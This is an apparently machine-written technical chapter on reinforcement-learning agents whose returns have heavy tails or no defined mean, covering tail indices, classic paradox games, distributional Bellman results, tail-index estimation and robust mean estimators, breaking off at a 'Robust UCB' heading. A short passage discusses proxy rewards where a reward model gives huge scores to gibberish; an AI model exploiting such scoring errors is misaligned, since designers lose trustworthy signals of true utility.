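# Designing agents whose return estimates have heavy tails or no defined mean

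## What it means for a return to have heavy tails or no mean

In reinforcement learning and decision theory, an agent is a system that chooses among actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and tries to get high scores. It usually estimates the average score each action would bring, then takes the action with the highest estimate. This works well when a moderate number of trials gives an accurate estimate, but badly when rare extreme scores make up much of the average. The agent can then go a long time without seeing an extreme score, and when one comes it can outweigh all the earlier scores. Some distributions of scores have no average at all, so the agent's estimate has no true value to approximate.

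A *reward* is the score that follows a single step. The *return* is the total reward over an episode or over time, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. A *policy* is the agent's rule for assigning a probability to each action in each situation. The return is random, and its *expectation*, or mean, is the sum of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. Its *variance* is the average squared distance from that mean. A *quantile* is a level that the return stays below with a given probability, and the median is the 50 per cent quantile.

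The simplest version of the problem is the multi-armed bandit. In each round, an agent picks one of a fixed set of actions, each with its own unknown reward distribution. The return of an action is a single reward, so the shape of its distribution can be studied on its own. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, analyse this agent by its *regret*, the expected reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. They allow rewards with infinite variance but require every action to have a finite mean, because regret is undefined otherwise.

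### The tail index and the sample mean

In many models of extreme values, the probability P(X > x) that a variable X exceeds a high level x is proportional to 1/x^a. The exponent a is the *tail index*, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. The simplest case is the Pareto distribution, where P(X > x) equals 1/x^a exactly for every x above a minimum, set to 1 from here on.

The tail index a determines which moments of a return X are finite. The k-th moment is the average of X^k, so the first moment is the mean, and the variance is finite only if the second moment is. Chen and Wang (2024) state in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that the k-th moment of a Pareto variable is infinite exactly when a is at most k. This is because the Pareto density is proportional to 1/x^(a+1), so the k-th moment is proportional to the integral of x^(k−a−1) out to infinity, which converges only when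 k is smaller than a.

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives a rough argument that the largest of n draws should lie near n^(1/a), the level that one draw in n exceeds. (The exponent in that paper is the density's, which equals the tail index plus 1 and is often confused with it.) The table applies both results to three Pareto distributions.

| Tail index | Mean | Variance | Median | Typical largest of 10,000 draws | Sample mean as data grow |
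|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 (third moment infinite) | 1.26 | about 22 | settles on 1.5, with error shrinking like n^(−1/2) |
| 1.5 | 3 | infinite | 1.59 | about 460 | settles on 3, with error shrinking like n^(−1/3) and occasional jumps |
| 0.8 | infinite | none | 2.38 | about 100,000 | never settles; its typical size grows like n^(1/4) |

The largest of the 10,000 draws adds about 0.002 to the sample mean at tail index 3, 0.05 at index 1.5, and 10 at index 0.8. At index 0.8, the sum of all the draws averages only about five times the largest draw, so that one draw typically makes up around a fifth of the total.

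At index 1.5 the mean exists and the sample mean converges to it, but the usual error bars are wrong. The central limit theorem, which makes averages roughly normal, needs a finite variance. Chen and Wang note that without one, properly scaled sums of the common heavy-tailed variables approach a *stable* distribution, which is also heavy-tailed. Halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times at index 3. Values above 100 occur once in a thousand draws but contribute a tenth of the mean, so an agent that has tried such an action two hundred times has usually not seen any of them.

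At index 0.8, the sample mean grows to infinity with probability one. Chen and Wang also report that, for independent Pareto draws with index at most 1, the average of several draws is at least as likely as a single draw to exceed any given level. If an agent has tried one action 10,000 times and an identical action 100 times, the first will tend to look roughly three times as good only because the agent has tried it more, since the typical sample mean at index 0.8 grows like n^(1/4).

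### Infinite means and undefined means

A mean can be missing because it is infinite or because it has no value at all, and the two cases cause different trouble.

The St Petersburg game is the classic infinite case. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player 2^n dollars if that takes n flips. The prize of 2 dollars has probability 1/2, the prize of 4 has probability 1/4, the prize of 8 has probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize therefore adds exactly one dollar to the expectation:

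1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum has no finite limit, yet the player has a three in four chance of winning at most 4 dollars. An agent that maximises expected winnings should pay any finite amount to play once.

Such an agent also cannot rank prospects with infinite expectations against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game, which pays one dollar more than the St Petersburg game however the coin falls. The Petrograd game is plainly better, but both have the same infinite expectation. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson point out that any option with a nonzero chance, however small, of leading to the St Petersburg game also has infinite expectation.

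The Cauchy distribution has no defined mean. If someone stands one metre from an endless straight wall and kicks a ball towards it at a uniformly random angle, the point where the ball hits, measured left or right from the point directly opposite, follows this distribution. Its tail index is 1 on both sides. The positive half contributes plus infinity to the mean and the negative half contributes minus infinity, so their sum is undefined. Zero is the median, by symmetry, but it is not the mean.

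Averaging more draws from a standard Cauchy distribution does not give a better estimate of its centre. Every distribution has a characteristic function, the expected value of e^(itX) for each number t, which exists even where the mean does not and identifies the distribution uniquely. For the standard Cauchy it is e^(−|t|). In an average of n draws, each draw is divided by n, so it contributes a factor e^(−|t|/n). Because the draws are independent, these n factors multiply, which gives e^(−|t|) again. The average of a million draws therefore has the same distribution as one draw, and it still lands more than one unit from the centre half the time.

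An agent might have to choose between two actions with Cauchy-distributed returns, identical except that one is centred at 1 and the other at 0. The difference between their sample means is also Cauchy, with centre 1 and twice the spread, and it falls below zero with probability 0.35. An agent that compares sample means therefore picks the lower-centred action about 35 per cent of the time, whether it has tried each action ten times or ten million times. An agent that compared sample medians would soon stop making this mistake.

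A coin game can also have an undefined mean. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004, the player wins 2^n/n if the first heads comes on an odd flip n and pays 2^n/n if it comes on an even one. Adding the terms of the expectation in the order of the flips gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which converges to about 0.69. Another order gives half of that, and the terms can be rearranged to give any total. Nover and Hájek imagine the payoffs written on cards that someone drops and restacks, which changes the "expected value" without changing the game.

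### Why a cap on rewards does not remove the problem

Any actual return is bounded, because no bank can pay 2^n dollars for every n and a computer stores numbers of limited size. Its mean and all its higher moments therefore exist.

A capped return has a mean, but the data may not reveal it. Suppose returns follow a Pareto distribution with index 0.8 and minimum value 1, and every value above a cap B is reduced to B. The mean is then 5 × B^0.2 − 4, which is 46 for a cap of a hundred thousand and 496 for a cap of ten billion. About nine times in ten, an agent that draws a thousand samples will see nothing as high as even the lower cap. Its data would then be the same under either cap, although the true mean differs roughly tenfold depending on which cap someone chose.

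*Sampling from naturally truncated power laws* (2009) reaches a similar conclusion for finite populations. When the tail index is below 1, the mean of a small sample usually falls well short of the population mean. In the paper's model, the probability that a sample of m from a population of M has a mean above the population's is about (2/π) × √(m/M), or 0.6 per cent for a hundred draws from a million. The paper finds no systematic shift when the index is above 1.

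Chen and Wang defend unbounded models because such models often fit the observed range better, and because sample averages can keep drifting even when the quantity is bounded in theory. They collect many estimates of the tail index near or below 1, including 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, and below 1 for the financial returns on some technological innovations. None of these estimates describes the returns of a learning agent, whose designer often caps the rewards at modest values, so they show only that such tails are common in the world where agents might act.

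Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) take the same practical approach to language models in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A model with a limited context can produce only finitely many texts, so their scores have a maximum. They still count a score as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

### What different authors mean by "heavy-tailed"

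The term covers several conditions, and a guarantee under one of them can be worthless under another.

Kwa and colleagues use the broadest definition, which calls the distribution of X heavy-tailed if e^(tx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive t. This means the tail probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Such a variable has no finite exponential moments, meaning that the average of e^(tX) is infinite for every positive t. Many standard proofs work by bounding this average, so they don't apply. A heavy-tailed variable can still have a finite mean and variance.

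In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) assume a narrower family of tails, called *sub-Weibull*, where P(|X| ≥ t) is at most 2 × exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some scale K. They reserve "genuinely heavy" for θ between 0 and 1. Every ordinary moment, including the mean, is finite under this bound whatever the value of θ, and no Pareto distribution satisfies it.

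In other papers on learning, "heavy-tailed" means infinite variance, often with a finite moment of order 1+ε for some ε > 0. Bubeck and colleagues study this case, and a Pareto distribution with index 1.5 is an example.

These conditions differ greatly in practice. A Weibull tail with θ = 1/2, where P(X > x) = exp(−√x), and a Pareto tail with index 1.5 are both heavy in the broad sense. The probability of exceeding 100 is about 1 in 22,000 for the Weibull and 1 in 1,000 for the Pareto. The probability of exceeding 10,000 is around 4 in 10^44 for the Weibull and one in a million for the Pareto. In a fast simulation, an agent would see a return above 10,000 within an afternoon under the Pareto tail, but could run for the age of the universe without seeing one under the Weibull tail.

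In the chapters that follow, "heavy-tailed" has the broad meaning unless the text adds a condition such as infinite variance or a tail index.

### Real extremes and false ones, estimates and substitutes

An extreme score can be a real outcome or a scoring error. A research programme that fails for years and then yields a cure has a heavy-tailed return, and the cure is real. A reward model, a network trained on human judgments to score text, may give a huge score to a string of gibberish by mistake. Kwa and colleagues write the *proxy reward* that the agent is trained on as U = V + X, where V is the *true utility*, what the designers want, and X is the error. Either V or X may have the heavy tail. An agent that sees only U cannot tell which from the shape of the distribution, because both cases can produce the same histogram of scores. But the two cases call for different responses. Discounting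 extreme scores is the obvious safeguard against the gibberish, but it throws away most of the value in the research programme.

Estimating a mean robustly also differs from replacing it with another objective. A robust mean estimator limits the influence of extreme samples but still estimates the mean, and Bubeck and colleagues build their agents on estimators of this kind. A median-maximising agent instead chooses the action with the highest median reward. Suppose both agents must choose between a certain reward of 2 and a Pareto reward with index 1.5 and minimum 1, which has mean 3 and median 1.59. With enough data, the mean-maximising agent chooses the Pareto reward and the median-maximising agent chooses the certain 2, though neither has made an estimation error.

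If the tail index drops to 0.8, the robust estimator still produces a number, but the return has no finite mean for that number to approximate. The estimate depends on how heavily the estimator trims extreme values. The agent then has a target other than the mean, even though its designer never decided to change it.

### What "sane behaviour" will mean

An agent's choices should settle as data accumulate. If two copies of the agent gather separate large samples from the same actions, they should nearly always make the same choice, apart from ties. But with two Cauchy actions, two copies of the mean-maximiser disagree about 46 per cent of the time, however long they sample.

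A choice should also not depend on one sample or on an arbitrary setting. If deleting one of ten thousand observations reverses the decision, or if moving a cap from one unreachable value to another does, the agent is responding to an accident of its history or configuration. The order of summation in the Pasadena game is one such arbitrary setting.

The agent should also limit what it will sacrifice for a tiny chance of a huge score. This condition is the most open to dispute. Hájek and Nover, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, point out that the St Petersburg game is at least as good as a version called off after any fixed number of flips. The values of those shortened games rise without limit as the number of flips grows, so the full game must be worth any finite price. The argument is hard to fault if the payoffs are real and the agent sets no upper limit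 on their value. It is much weaker if the huge score may be an error in the reward signal, because the agent then has as much reason to distrust a score nobody has ever checked as to pursue it.

These conditions are a minimum. A useless agent that ignores its data and always takes the first action on the list would meet all of them, as long as that action uses few resources. So we also have to judge each design by how much real value it gives up for stability. That loss is largest when the extreme returns are real.

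## How heavy tails pass from rewards to returns, and how they are measured

An agent that acts over many steps adds up many rewards, and the tail of the total need not match the tail of any single one. Let R be the first reward, G the whole return, and γ (gamma) the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks every reward once for each step of delay. The rewards after the first form another return G′, which starts one step later and counts γ times as much:

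G = R + γG′

Most of reinforcement learning uses the average of this equation, the ordinary Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The *distributional Bellman equation* makes the stronger requirement that both sides have the same probability distribution, where G′ is a fresh draw from the return distribution of the next state. When expected returns are infinite, the averaged equation becomes ∞ = ∞, but the distributional equation still constrains the distribution of returns.

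### When a return has a distribution

*On solutions of the distributional Bellman equation* (Gerstenberg, Neininger and Spiegel, 2023) considers finitely many states and actions, a fixed policy and a constant discount factor γ, and lets the rewards have any distribution. It shows that the equation has a solution if and only if the average of log⁺|R| is finite, where R is the reward and log⁺ x is log x for x above 1 and zero otherwise. In that case, the discounted sum of rewards converges with probability one from every starting state, and its distribution is the only solution. An agent can approach this solution by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation.

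The reward only has to pass this test in *essential* states, which the agent can always return to no matter where it goes after leaving them. The agent visits any other state only finitely many times, and finitely many terms don't affect whether a sum converges.

A logarithm appears because discounting is exponential. The reward t steps ahead exceeds 1 after discounting only if log|R| exceeds t × log(1/γ). The probabilities of these events sum over all t to roughly the average of log⁺|R| divided by log(1/γ). When that total is finite, only finitely many discounted rewards exceed 1, and a slight variation of the argument shows that later discounted rewards shrink geometrically.

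This is a very weak requirement. Pareto rewards meet it for every tail index a, even 0.01, because the logarithm of a Pareto variable with minimum 1 has mean 1/a. Rewards fail it only when their tail is far heavier, such as P(R > x) = 1/log x. With γ = 0.9, the reward t steps ahead then has a chance of about 9.5/t of exceeding 1 after discounting. Those chances add up to infinity, so terms above 1 keep arriving and the return diverges. A wide range of returns meet the requirement and have a median and every other quantile, but no mean.

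Earlier proofs did not cover that range. Gerstenberg and colleagues explain that those proofs compared distributions using the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. That approach needs a finite moment of order 1 or higher, so it applies only when the mean exists.

### Cauchy and Pareto rewards

Suppose each step gives an independent standard Cauchy reward and γ is 0.9. The reward t steps ahead contributes a factor e^(−0.9^t × |u|) to the characteristic function of G at the number u. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the product of these factors is e^(−10|u|), the characteristic function of a Cauchy distribution with ten times the scale of a single reward. The Bellman equation gives the same answer, since the scale c of G must satisfy c = 1 + 0.9c.

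Adding up rewards usually helps an agent tell policies apart, because the noise partly cancels. Suppose two policies have rewards centred on 1 and 0. If the rewards are normal with standard deviation 1, the worse policy scores higher 24 per cent of the time on a single step, but only 0.1 per cent of the time over a whole discounted return. This is because the gap between the centres grows to 10, while the standard deviation of each return grows only to 2.3. If the rewards are Cauchy, the gap and the scale both grow tenfold, so the worse policy still scores higher 35 per cent of the time, the same rate already found for two such actions.

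For independent Pareto rewards, a very large return nearly always comes from one very large reward and not from several fairly large ones. The probability that G exceeds a high level x is therefore close to the sum of the probabilities that each discounted reward does so alone:

P(G > x) ≈ (1 + γ^a + γ^(2a) + …) / x^a = 1/(1 − γ^a) × 1/x^a

The return has the same tail index a as the rewards, but its tail probability is larger by a constant factor. For a = 0.8, that factor is about 12.4 at γ = 0.9 and about 125 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, the return therefore exceeds 23x about as often as a single reward exceeds x, for large x. If the reward were constant, the return would be only ten times the reward.

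Gerstenberg and colleagues prove a general version in which states have different reward distributions. The return has the same tail index as the heaviest-tailed reward the agent can reach, however rarely the agent reaches it. Suppose every state gives a reward of 1 except a rare one, which the agent occupies with probability 1 in 1,000 at each later step and which gives a Pareto reward of index 0.8. From an ordinary state, P(G > x) is then about 0.011/x^0.8 for large x, so the mean return is infinite. Yet in a hundred-step trial, the agent has a nine in ten chance of receiving only rewards of 1.

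At least when γ is constant, a return is never heavier-tailed than the rewards it can contain. If rewards have size at most K, the return has size at most K/(1 − γ). Similarly, if the rewards have finite moments of a given order, so does the return. *On Policy Evaluation Algorithms in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Gerstenberg, Neininger and Spiegel, 2024) states this for every positive order, including orders below 1.

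### How bounded rewards can give a return with no mean

The bound K/(1 − γ) fails when the discount is random. An agent that reinvests its earnings has a random discount, because each step's outcome scales all later rewards. Suppose every step gives a reward of exactly 1, and a fair coin flip after each step decides whether all later rewards are multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.5. If A is this random factor, then G = 1 + AG′.

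The return is finite with probability one. Log A averages −0.144, so after t steps the product of the factors is typically near 0.87^t and the sum converges. But A averages exactly 1 and the factors are independent, so the expected reward at every future step is 1. The expected return is therefore 1 + 1 + 1 + …, the same divergent sum as in the St Petersburg game.

After 100 steps, the product of the factors has a mean of 1 but a median below one millionth. More than half of the mean comes from runs with at least 75 favourable factors out of 100. If each factor is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, about one run in 3.5 million has that many.

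A theorem of Harry Kesten's, later rediscovered by Grincevičius and extended by Goldie, describes the tail of the return G. Kevei (2016), in *Implicit renewal theory in the arithmetic case*, states it for any equation of the form G = B + AG′ with A never negative. Let κ be the positive number for which the average of A^κ equals 1. Under mild moment conditions on A and B, P(G > x) falls like 1/x^κ, provided that log A does not take only multiples of one fixed number. In the coin example κ is 1, exactly the boundary at which the return stops having a finite mean. Goldie's formula for the constant gives P(G > x) ≈ 7.6/x for large x.

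A further constant discount of 0.9 makes the mean finite again. The factors become 1.35 and 0.45, the expected return is 10, and κ rises to about 1.93, so the variance is still infinite. Stopping after 1,000 steps also gives a finite mean, exactly 1,000, but it is of little use to a learner because the sample mean of ten thousand such runs would typically be below 100.

Heavy tails can thus enter a return through the rewards or through the random factors, and *A note on the Kesten–Grincevičius–Goldie theorem* (2015) gives results for both. By Grey's theorem, if the average of A^κ is below 1 and a slightly higher moment of A is finite, the return has a power-law tail of index κ exactly when the reward does. A constant γ always meets these conditions, so the Pareto return kept its index. If the rewards have light enough tails, the random factors determine the index through Kesten's condition.

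The St Petersburg game also satisfies an equation of this form. Half the time it pays 2 and ends, and otherwise the player faces the same game with every prize doubled, so A is 0 or 2 and averages 1. The proviso about log A excludes this case. Kevei uses the game to show that the tail then never settles into a clean power law, and x × P(G > x) swings between 1 and 2 however large x becomes.

### Estimating a tail index

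A designer who doesn't know the reward distribution has to estimate the tail index a from observed returns, usually with the *Hill estimator*. To compute it, the designer takes the k largest returns, divides each by the (k+1)th largest, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal. This works because log(X/u) has mean 1/a for a Pareto variable X above a threshold u.

Suppose the six largest of 120 returns are 200, 80, 50, 32, 26 and 20. With k = 5, the ratios of the top five to the sixth have natural logarithms 2.30, 1.39, 0.92, 0.47 and 0.26. These average 1.07, so the estimated tail index is the reciprocal, 0.94, which would imply that the mean is undefined. If the largest return had been 100, the estimate would be 1.08, which would imply a finite mean. Even if the tail is exactly Pareto, the 95 per cent confidence interval from these five values runs from 0.3 to 1.9.

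A quantile plot shows the same information. It has the logarithm of each large return on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of its rank on the vertical axis. A Pareto tail gives a straight line whose slope is minus the tail index. In the example, the line from the first point to the fifth has slope −0.79. Curvature is a sign that the tail is not a pure power law, although five points are too few to show any.

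The relative error of the Hill estimator is about 1/√k, where k is the number of tail observations. Distinguishing an index of 0.95 from 1 with 95 per cent confidence therefore takes around 1,500 tail observations, or 30,000 returns if the top 5 per cent count as the tail. This calculation ignores bias, which depends on the threshold where the tail is taken to begin. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, explain that a high threshold leaves few observations, while a low one includes ordinary values that distort the estimate. They review more than 40 ways of choosing the threshold. The size of the bias depends on finer features of the distribution that they consider extremely difficult to estimate.

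Researchers commonly plot the estimate for every k, which is called a *Hill plot*, and read the index off a flat stretch. Chen and Wang show a Hill plot for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta that is stable near the top 5 per cent of the data, with an index of about 0.85. They also cite data on AT&T shares whose plot never flattens. *A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes* (2023) reports another plot that has no flat stretch. For the same data, maximum likelihood gives 1.28 with the threshold at the 80 per cent quantile and 1.67 at the 90 per cent quantile. As a rough guide, Chen and Wang suggest using the top 1 to 5 per cent of the data. Belzile and Davison reject fixed percentages in principle, because the estimator converges to the right value only if the share of data used shrinks as the sample grows.

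The Hill estimator has two other weaknesses that matter for learning agents in particular. Its estimate changes when a constant is added to every return, although the tail index does not. Adding 20 to each return in the example moves the estimate from 0.94 to 1.40, so a harmless-looking bonus could make returns with no defined mean appear to have one. The estimator is also sensitive to dependence between successive observations, and returns computed from overlapping stretches of experience are strongly dependent.

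The errors can be large in big samples too. *Monte Carlo-based tail exponent estimator* (2012) tests the Hill estimator on simulated heavy-tailed data and finds it useless on the most extreme 1 per cent, even with 100,000 points. In *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, the simulated variables have infinite variance because their true index is just below 2, yet the Hill estimates can be above 2. An agent that updates its estimate as data arrive will also see it jump abruptly. *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (2026) shows this happening as each new extreme arrives in a stream of 10,000 draws, and proposes a smoother estimator based on record values.

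Small errors in the index become large errors in the probabilities an agent extrapolates from it. If the true index is 1 and the estimate is 1.1, the agent will judge an event of size one million to be about a quarter as likely as it is. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026) therefore looks for estimators that rarely overestimate the index. It proves that no other scale-invariant estimator using the same observations can make overestimates become rare faster than a rescaled Hill estimator does, unless it has more bias.

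### Why a sample cannot settle whether the mean exists

However carefully the tail is measured, a finite sample cannot by itself show whether the mean exists. As the capped Pareto returns showed, a cap far above the data gives the returns a finite mean but leaves most samples unchanged. Similarly, mixing any well-behaved distribution with a Pareto variable of index 0.8 that appears on average once in 100n draws makes the mean infinite, yet about 99 per cent of samples of size n contain no Pareto draw. To conclude anything about the mean, the analyst has to assume that the pattern in the observed tail continues beyond the data.

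That assumption can fail for ordinary distributions. Lognormal returns, for example, have finite moments of every order. If their logarithms have a standard deviation of 3, the Hill estimate of the tail index from a very large sample is about 0.80 on the top 5 per cent, 0.98 on the top 1 per cent and 1.4 on the top 0.01 per cent. An analyst with a few thousand returns would probably get an estimate below 1 and report an infinite mean. The mean is finite, at 90 times the median, and half of it comes from the largest 1 in 740 returns.

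The mean-excess plot, a popular diagnostic, assumes that the mean is finite, which is what needs to be checked. It shows the average amount by which observations above a threshold exceed it, and a straight line indicates a power-law tail. Chen and Wang note that the method breaks down for infinite-mean models, where the true average excess is infinite at every threshold but the plot still shows finite values.

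*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) reports that infinite-mean models fit the loss data it surveys better overall, but acknowledges that nobody can be certain any real dataset came from such a model.

So an estimated tail index is best read as describing the range the data cover, and in that sense even a bounded return can have one. Belzile and Davison discuss a similar idea for extrapolation in general, that a model fitted at a reachable threshold can predict better than the theoretical limit because real data may approach the limit too slowly for it to matter. *Lévy-Flow Models* (2026) reports a Hill estimate of 2.52 for changes in the S&P 500 share index, but treats it only as evidence that a normal distribution is inadequate, partly because two of the distributions the paper fits have no power-law tail.

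### Tail indices in payoffs that agents face

Financial markets offer the most data, though a "return" there is the relative change in a price over one period, which is closer to what this field calls a reward. *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations* uses every trade on three major US markets in 1994 and 1995, and finds tail indices of 3.1 for gains and 2.84 for losses, over a range from two to a hundred standard deviations. At these values the mean and variance exist, but moments from about the third upwards do not. Later work has weakened the claim that an index of 3 is universal. *Financial Return Distributions* (2021) describes indices between 2.5 and 4 depending on the stock, and concludes that the pattern shouldn't be called a law. These estimates all concern price changes, but a trading agent that borrows or reinvests also multiplies its gains and losses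 over time. When Kesten's condition holds, the agent's return can therefore have a heavier tail than the price changes do.

Insurers and banks bear much more extreme losses. Chen and Wang cite Moscadelli's 2004 analysis of bank losses from errors, fraud and system failures, in which the tail indices for eight lines of business range from 0.7 to 1.2. Six are below 1, but only two by a statistically significant margin. Chen and Wang also cite a tail index of about 0.9 for a French insurer's marine losses, and indices of 1 or less for cost overruns in information technology projects. An agent that underwrites policies or plans such projects might therefore face losses with no usable mean.

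The measurements closest to a learning agent's situation come from online experiments, in which a company shows a change to some users and compares them with the rest. Choosing which changes to test and keep is much like a bandit problem. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, study about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, averaging about 20 million users each. They treat each measured effect as a true effect plus normally distributed noise. They fit the true effects with a Student t-distribution, whose degrees of freedom equal its tail index. As a rougher check, they measure the slope of a rank plot of the 30 largest measured effects.

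| Outcome | Fitted index of true effects | Index from the rank plot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of searches that succeed | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| Short-run measure 1 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Short-run measure 2 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Short-run measure 3 | 1.32 | 1.93 |
| Long-run measure 1 | 4.00 | 2.36 |
| Long-run measure 2 | 3.79 | 4.24 |

The two methods differ by almost a factor of two for one long-run measure, and Azevedo and colleagues warn that the rank plots are based on few points. The fitted values have a different weakness, because the t-distribution has a power-law tail built in. The first row shows that a bounded quantity can have a heavy observed tail. It measures a share of searches, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, but the largest measured improvement, about 1.5 per cent, was 24 times the standard deviation across experiments.

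These extremes are probably real effects rather than noise. In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) use a fitted tail index of 1.31 to calculate how much an analyst should discount a measured effect. Small effects are mostly luck and should be discounted heavily, but outliers should hardly be discounted at all, because normal noise almost never produces one in a test with millions of users. They cite evidence of similar tails at Facebook and eBay. Three of the four short-run outcomes at Bing have fitted indices between 1 and 2, where the mean exists but the variance is infinite. An agent choosing among such changes therefore has a mean to estimate, but it cannot rely on the ordinary average to converge quickly.

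## Estimating a mean that exists from extreme samples

An agent that ranks actions by average reward compares them again in every round, so even a rare estimation failure will eventually happen. Let δ be the probability that an estimate misses the true mean by more than its stated error. Bubeck and colleagues use an analysis in which δ falls like 1/t² as the number of rounds t grows. By the thousandth round, the agent therefore needs an error bound that fails at most once in a million times, and the ordinary average cannot provide a useful one when tails are heavy.

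### How the sample mean fails

By Chebyshev's inequality, the sample mean of n independent rewards with variance v is within √(v/(nδ)) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. If the rewards are normally distributed, the bound shrinks to about √(2v × log(1/δ)/n). With v = 1 and δ at one in a million, the first bound is 1,000/√n and the second is 5.3/√n.

The sample mean's error can be about as large as the first bound allows. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1,000 with probability one in a million and otherwise nothing. Its variance is about 1 and its mean is 0.001. An agent that tries it a thousand times has about a one in a thousand chance of getting this reward, which would raise its sample mean to 1. Chebyshev's inequality gives the same one in a thousand as the bound on the probability of an error that large. For normal rewards with the same variance, such an error would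 be 32 standard errors, which never happens in practice. Bubeck and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that the sample mean's error must grow like a power of 1/δ, whether or not the variance is finite.

Robust estimators replace the power of 1/δ by a logarithm. They need a finite moment of order 1+ε for some ε between 0 and 1, and their error shrinks like

(log(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε))

At ε = 1, where the variance is finite, the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. At ε = 0.25, halving the error takes 32 times as much data. No estimator can improve on this rate. *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Tamás, Szentpéteri and Csáji, 2024) states the matching lower bound. For any estimator, sample size and δ, there is a distribution with the given moment for which the error is at least this large, up to a constant, with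 probability δ.

### Four robust estimators

The *truncated mean* counts very large rewards as zero. If u is an upper bound on the average of |X|^(1+ε), the estimator adds up only those rewards X_t that satisfy

|X_t| ≤ (u × t / log(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε))

and divides the total by n. Discarding everything above a threshold B changes the mean by at most u/B^ε, and the rewards that remain are bounded, so standard inequalities apply to them. The threshold rises with t so that the first error shrinks without letting the second grow too fast. The designer has to know both ε and u. The estimator also treats zero as special, so adding a constant to every reward can change which ones it discards.

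The *median-of-means* splits the rewards into k blocks of equal size, averages each block, and takes the median of the block averages. If the error bars are wide enough, each block average falls outside them with probability at most 1/4. The median falls outside only if at least half the block averages do so in the same direction, which has probability at most e^(−k/8), so about 8 × log(1/δ) blocks are enough to keep the failure probability at most δ. Computing the estimate requires neither ε nor a moment bound, and the error depends on how widely the rewards spread around their mean, not on how far they are from zero.

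*Catoni's estimator*, named after the statistician Olivier Catoni, weakens extreme rewards gradually. It is the number m that solves

ψ(s(X_1 − m)) + … + ψ(s(X_n − m)) = 0

where ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x, and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x). If ψ(x) were simply x, the solution would be the sample mean. The actual ψ is close to x near zero but grows only logarithmically, so a reward a hundred times further out pulls only a little harder. The scale s depends on n, δ and an upper bound v on the variance:

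s² = 2L / (n × (v + 2vL/(n − 2L))), with L = log(1/δ)

When n is at least 4L, the error is at most 2√(vL/n), which has a smaller constant than the other estimators' bounds. The guarantee that Bubeck and colleagues use requires a finite variance, so it doesn't cover a Pareto reward with index 1.5.

*Huber's estimator* solves a similar equation but clips each difference X_i − m to the interval [−τ, τ], where τ is a threshold. This is equivalent to minimising a loss that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The estimator extends easily to regression, so it appears mostly in bandits with many related actions.

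### One sample with an outlier

Suppose an agent receives these 15 rewards from one action, in this order:

2, 3, 1, 4, 3, 5, 2, 60, 1, 3, 4, 2, 2, 3, 1

The designer knows that the mean is at most 3 and the variance at most 16, so the average of X² is at most 25. The designer accepts δ = 0.05. The sample mean is 96/15 = 6.4, well above the designer's upper bound of 3.

The truncation threshold is √(25t/3.0), which rises from 2.9 at the first reward to 11.2 at the last. Only the reward of 60 exceeds its threshold, so the truncated mean is 36/15 = 2.4. The five blocks of three rewards average 2, 4, 21, 3 and 2, so the median-of-means is 3. For Catoni's estimator, s is 0.122 and the solution is m = 4.6. With τ = 5, Huber's estimate is the solution to 14m − 36 = 5, which is m = 2.9.

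The last column of the table shows the same calculations with the outlier at 6,000 in place of 60.

| Estimator | Supplied in advance | Cost of each new reward | Outlier 60 | Outlier 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | nothing | constant | 6.4 | 402.4 |
| Truncated mean | δ, ε and u | constant | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Median-of-means | δ | memory of order log(1/δ), time of order log log(1/δ) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
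| Catoni | δ and v | memory for all past rewards | 4.6 | 10.5 |
| Huber | threshold τ | memory for all past rewards, in its plain form | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Fifteen rewards are too few for some of the guarantees. Median-of-means, for example, would need about 25 blocks at this δ, and so at least that many rewards.

The truncated mean depends on where zero is. If every reward rises by 10 and u is raised to match, the estimate rises by only 7.7, because the early thresholds are low and the estimator now discards the first two rewards as well.

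All of this depends on the designer's variance bound being correct. A robust estimator can safely ignore an outlier only because the bound implies that such outliers are too rare to affect the mean much. If the action really paid 60 once in every 15 tries, the mean would be about 6.4 and the truncated mean would be badly wrong, but the variance would also be above 200, violating the bound of 16.

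### Robust UCB

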